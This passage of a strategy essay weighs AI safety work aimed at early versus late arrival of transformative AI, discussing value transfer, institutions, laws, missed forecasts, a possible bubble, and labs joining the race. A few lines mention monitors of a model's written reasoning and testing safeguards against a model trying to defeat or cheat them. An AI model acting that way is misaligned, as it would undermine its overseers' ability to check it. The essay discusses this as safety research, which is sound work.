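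The argument doesn't support projects whose benefits depend on AI coming late. If AI arrives in 2028, it can't complete a politician's rise from state to national office, or give a new institution the ten years of good conduct that would make people trust it. Some research has the same limit. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that studies of human ageing have to follow slow processes for years, and that the more data people collect now, the more a later AI can use.

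If AI is likely to come late, these projects have the strongest case for funding today, because neither a larger budget in 2031 nor better AI can make up for the lost years. They are a small part of all slow work. A funder could fund the most promising of them now and postpone most research on the AI systems of the 2040s until researchers know what those systems are.

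## Whether work for early arrival keeps its value if AI comes later

If work done for early arrival is still useful in 2035, the field loses little by concentrating on it now. In his reply to Ord's Forethought essay, Greenblatt says he expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to longer ones in most areas, and to do little harm there. He thinks work aimed at longer timelines tends to transfer less well to shorter ones. He adds that people preparing for early arrival should still consider what harm their projects might do if AI comes late. He gives no examples to support these expectations.

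### How much has to carry over

In the illustrative case, the best share for short-timeline worlds was 46% if nothing carried over, and 46% / (1 − t) if short-timeline work kept a fraction t of its value in longer-timeline worlds. If longer-timeline work also keeps a fraction s of its value in short ones, the best share becomes

0.46 / (1 − t) − 0.54 × s / (1 − s).

The last column of the table shows what fraction of its budget an optimally divided field could lose and still do as well as a field with an 80% share. A negative t means the work does harm if AI comes late.

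| Carried over to longer worlds (t) | Carried over to short worlds (s) | Best share for short worlds | Cost of an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46% | 24% |
| 50% | 0 | 92% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 74% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 4% |
| −20% | 0 | 38% | 65% |

Greenblatt's case for a heavy tilt toward short-timeline work depends on both parts of his claim. If half the value carried over in each direction, the best share for short-timeline work would be lower than with no transfer. But choosing the wrong share would then cost the field only 4% of its budget, because most work would be useful whenever AI arrived. So even if the field is overconcentrated on short timelines, the mistake matters less when work transfers well.

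Training people for early arrival plausibly keeps its value if AI comes later, since a researcher who trains for 2028 will probably still be working in 2035. But Nesov argues that unfinished theory can be handed to AI researchers, so work suited to late arrival may also keep its value if AI comes early.

### What would last until 2035

If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the same American president and roughly the same leading companies and technology as today. He expects far less to be the same in 2035, which falls in the presidential term after next. The technology could be very different, since the transformer design behind today's language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. A burst bubble may have destroyed today's leading companies. American export controls could have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry, or China may have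 invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment might be in double figures, and voters might be angry enough to support laws that no legislature would consider now.

Ord concludes from this that people should do more than avoid plans tied to today's details. He thinks they should be more open to approaches that couldn't work in the present world, and less ready to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments. He also thinks they should spend less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

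Suppose a project depends on today's technology, today's leading company and today's government, and each has an independent 75% chance of lasting until 2035. The project then keeps 42% of its expected value. That is just enough to justify an 80% share for work on early arrival, if work for later arrival has no value when AI comes early. At 60% each, the project keeps only 22%. So how much value a project keeps depends on how many of the three it needs.

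Trained people depend on the fewest conditions to stay useful if AI comes later. A researcher who spends 2027 building monitors for a company's language models learns how to design tests that a model can't easily cheat, and could use that skill on a different kind of AI at a different company. A change of government would barely affect the skill's usefulness. The main danger is that the researcher gives up. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, says that alarm helps people trapped in a burning house, but leaves them exhausted and no safer if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades. One commenter said this didn't match their experience, and expected to work about as hard whether timelines shortened by five years or lengthened by 15. Others thought that people who work 70-hour weeks for long periods would burn out.

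Methods vary more in how well they keep their value. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useless if later systems don't reason in words, but testing safeguards against a model that is trying to defeat them might still work. Bouchard argues that nobody can usefully prepare for AGI yet, because preparation depends on assumptions about science that doesn't exist, and that money spent once people know how to build AGI will achieve vastly more.

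At least one early method kept its value. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested reinforcement learning from human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games. In this method, people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. It later became a standard way to train chatbots, a technology that barely existed at the time. We can't infer from one success how many methods from 2017 are now forgotten, but it shows that people can do useful preparatory work before they know which systems it will apply to.

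The UK's AI Security Institute shows that an institution can survive a change of government. A Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour took office in 2024, kept it, and in 2025 gave it a new name and more emphasis on crime and national security. A new technology would make its tests obsolete, but its staff and legal standing would still be useful. If a new company took the lead, the institute would need to get access from that company.

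Other institutions adapt slowly. Bouchard recalls arguing around 2016 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was neglecting machine learning, and says the institute took a long time to hire its first machine learning researcher. The rush towards AI can also weaken institutions that would be useful on any timeline. A commenter associated with ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, wrote under her post that ALLFED and one similar group had shrunk, while at least five others had moved almost entirely to AI.

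A law can outlast the people who passed it, but its definitions may not fit later AI. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It would not have covered dangerous systems that companies later learned to build with less money or computing power. The bill partly addressed this problem by letting a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027. If a new company had taken the lead in AI, the law would still have applied to it as long as it did business in California, but a Chinese company might have ignored the law.

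Relationships seem likely to lose the most value if AI comes later. A safety researcher might spend years earning the trust of the person who decides when a company releases its models. That trust would be very valuable in 2028 but nearly worthless by 2035 if the company had failed. A close relationship with one administration can even be a handicap under the next, which is one reason to take Ord's advice about compromises seriously. Greenblatt's claim is therefore most plausible for trained people and least plausible for influence over today's leaders, although that influence is one of the main reasons people give for thinking effort counts for more if AI comes early.

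### When a named year passes

Academics who name a year for an event may mean a median, but Ord writes in the Forethought essay that most people hear it as the moment they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because so many people have heard of *AI 2027*. He thinks that by 2035 the people working on catastrophic AI risks could have lost much of their power after so many years without the effects they warned about.

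*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that the community around LessWrong pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the world in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. In the author's view, the community has followed one strategy for about two decades, frightening people into giving money, recruiting others or doing research.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the date, saying that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Another commenter replied that outsiders could hardly know this, because *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* had received far more publicity than other forecasts.

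Habryka agreed that the coverage was biased towards very short timelines. He thought this made sense, since early arrival is the case in which a reasonable humanity would have to act now. But he also expected many people to conclude that the field had confidently predicted early arrival, which he thought would cause "a bunch of social conflict" in most worlds. He said he would be excited to work with anyone who wanted to write something like *AI 2027* for longer timelines. The other commenter replied that short forecasts spread for reasons unrelated to strategy. Even if early arrival deserves extra attention, the attention it gets for being surprising is unlikely to be the right amount.

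Jason, a commenter on Bouchard's post, argued that AI safety laws need support from people outside the field. If those people associate AI safety with the belief that AGI is imminent, a crash in the AI industry could seriously, and perhaps permanently, damage the field's credibility. But Jason also saw a drawback to avoiding early dates, because policymakers are less likely to take strong action against something they expect decades from now.

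None of these people cites a survey or an experiment showing that missed forecasts have reduced public trust in the field. Their warnings are predictions, and 2027, the most obvious test of them, hasn't started. The loss of trust may also be smaller than Ord fears. Over the past 18 months, people who expected fast progress in AI's abilities have been more accurate than those who expected slow progress, which may have earned them some trust. And officials in 2035 may not remember what anyone said in 2025. A pollster could measure the effect by asking legislative staff, before and after the end of 2027, how much they trust particular AI safety organisations and whether they have heard of the scenario.

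### If the AI bubble bursts

In December 2025, Bouchard asked effective altruists to rethink their belief in imminent AGI once the AI bubble burst, and to search their consciences as they had after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. She feared they would instead reinterpret the evidence to show they had been right, or keep postponing their predicted dates a year at a time.

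The philosopher Richard Y Chappell replied that the question is whether the chance of imminent AGI is high enough to justify precautions. He argued that a crash wouldn't show it was unreasonable to think so, just as an election forecaster hasn't failed when a candidate with a 40% chance wins. Another critic, David T, pointed out that the internet kept growing after many overpromising companies collapsed. Henry Stanley thought that slower AI progress would probably be good news, and that being wrong about timelines was a much smaller mistake than being wrong about FTX.

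A commenter on *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* distinguishes two possibilities that these arguments tend to conflate. A crash could delay AGI by cutting off its funding, or it could be evidence that AGI was further away than investors had believed. A loss of funding could delay AGI even if the technology worked well. AGI that might have arrived early would then arrive late, and the companies where the safety field has most of its contacts would be weaker.

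Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, treats a crash as an opportunity. He expects that executives short of money would find it harder to resist restrictions, and that journalists would turn on them. But he thinks the field is badly placed to use this opportunity, because its core people have taken positions inside institutions, advising on how to make AI safe, assuming that models will quickly become generally useful. If he is right, years of work on relationships would lose their value just as laws became easier to pass.

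A year later there has been no crash of the kind Bouchard described, and events have overtaken several of her claims about AI's abilities:

- She wrote that optimism about AI rested on contrived, abstract benchmarks. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which nobody designed as tests for it.
- She quoted Ord's calculation that another big improvement from reinforcement learning would need a million times the total training compute, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that the age of scaling was over. Whatever the cost of that one method, AI progress did not stall in 2026.
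- She mocked forecasters for moving their AGI dates later. In 2026 many of them moved their dates earlier.
- She put the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.05%. Even Erdil's 20% for AI beyond any human expert before 2029 is at least 400 times her figure, for a much shorter period.

Bouchard's claim that AI had little financial value for businesses is harder to judge, because AI's effects on total output and employment remain small. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of progress in self-driving cars or computer vision, which she thought people overestimated. She has continued her criticism, publishing a post in October 2026 called "The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI". Her request for outside experts to review the field's research doesn't depend on any of the forecasts, and researchers who want their work to remain useful until 2035 have good reason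 to agree to it.

### Gambles, and joining the race

Some short-timeline work could do harm if AI comes late. In a discussion of *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, one commenter was extremely worried by "plays for variance", risky actions that appeal only to someone who thinks the situation is otherwise nearly lost. The commenter thought that such plays usually do more harm if AI comes late than good if it comes early, and that people favour them because they treat their timelines as a single date.

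If the probability of early arrival is 0.3, a gamble is worth taking only if it does more than 2.3 times as much good in the early worlds as it does harm in the later ones. At 0.6, the good only has to exceed two-thirds of the harm. The commenter's argument is therefore weaker for someone who accepts the forecasts of November 2026, but part of it doesn't depend on when AI arrives. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the person who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. The person who replied expected AI fairly soon but agreed that the point was very important for the movement as a whole, and wanted funders to hedge.

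Even campaigning for caution can be risky. In a comment on Bouchard's post, David T argued that a well-reasoned law to pause AI could do significant harm if the AI it stopped would never have become dangerous and would have helped medical researchers.

The most serious charge is that belief in early arrival gave people a reason to build the technology themselves. One reader raised this in reply to Greenblatt's claim that short-timeline work does little harm. To this reader, Anthropic and others seemed to reason that AI could come soon, so they should get to the frontier and do their best to make it safe, and then they advance the frontier. A second reader thought this irrelevant because AGI companies exist to build AGI, and their structures don't allow them to slow down voluntarily, whatever justifications their staff believe. The first replied that the staff may see it differently, that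 they chose to work there and keep choosing to, and that the point also applies to people who fund the companies in the hope of reducing risk.

The second reader excuses individuals too easily. A company's structure may leave its staff little room to slow it down, but people chose to found, fund and join the company. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* says that ideas from AI alignment, effective altruism and the LessWrong community played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter adds that supporting Anthropic without trust in its leaders only means "adding another player to an AI arms race". The commenter would prefer a world without any of the three companies, but is quite uncertain about this.

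Belief in early arrival can't easily explain all three labs. DeepMind dates from 2010 and OpenAI from 2015, the year in which Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought arrival after more than 20 years was four or five times as likely as arrival before then. The founders may have expected AI sooner than that, but people in the field had reasons to join in long before 2027 became a widely discussed date. The charge fits Anthropic better, since it started in 2021 and its chief executive has been one of the most prominent advocates of short timelines.

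If joining the race to build AI makes it arrive sooner, every slow safety project loses value. Suppose AI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year. Bringing it forward by one year then cuts by 13% the expected value of each project that has to finish before AI arrives. Nobody has shown how far Anthropic's entry moved the date, and its founders might have moved it just as much if they had stayed at OpenAI. Ordinary safety research can also bring AI forward, though by less. Reinforcement learning from human feedback lasted well as a safety method partly because it made chatbots much more pleasant to use, which also made them easier to sell.
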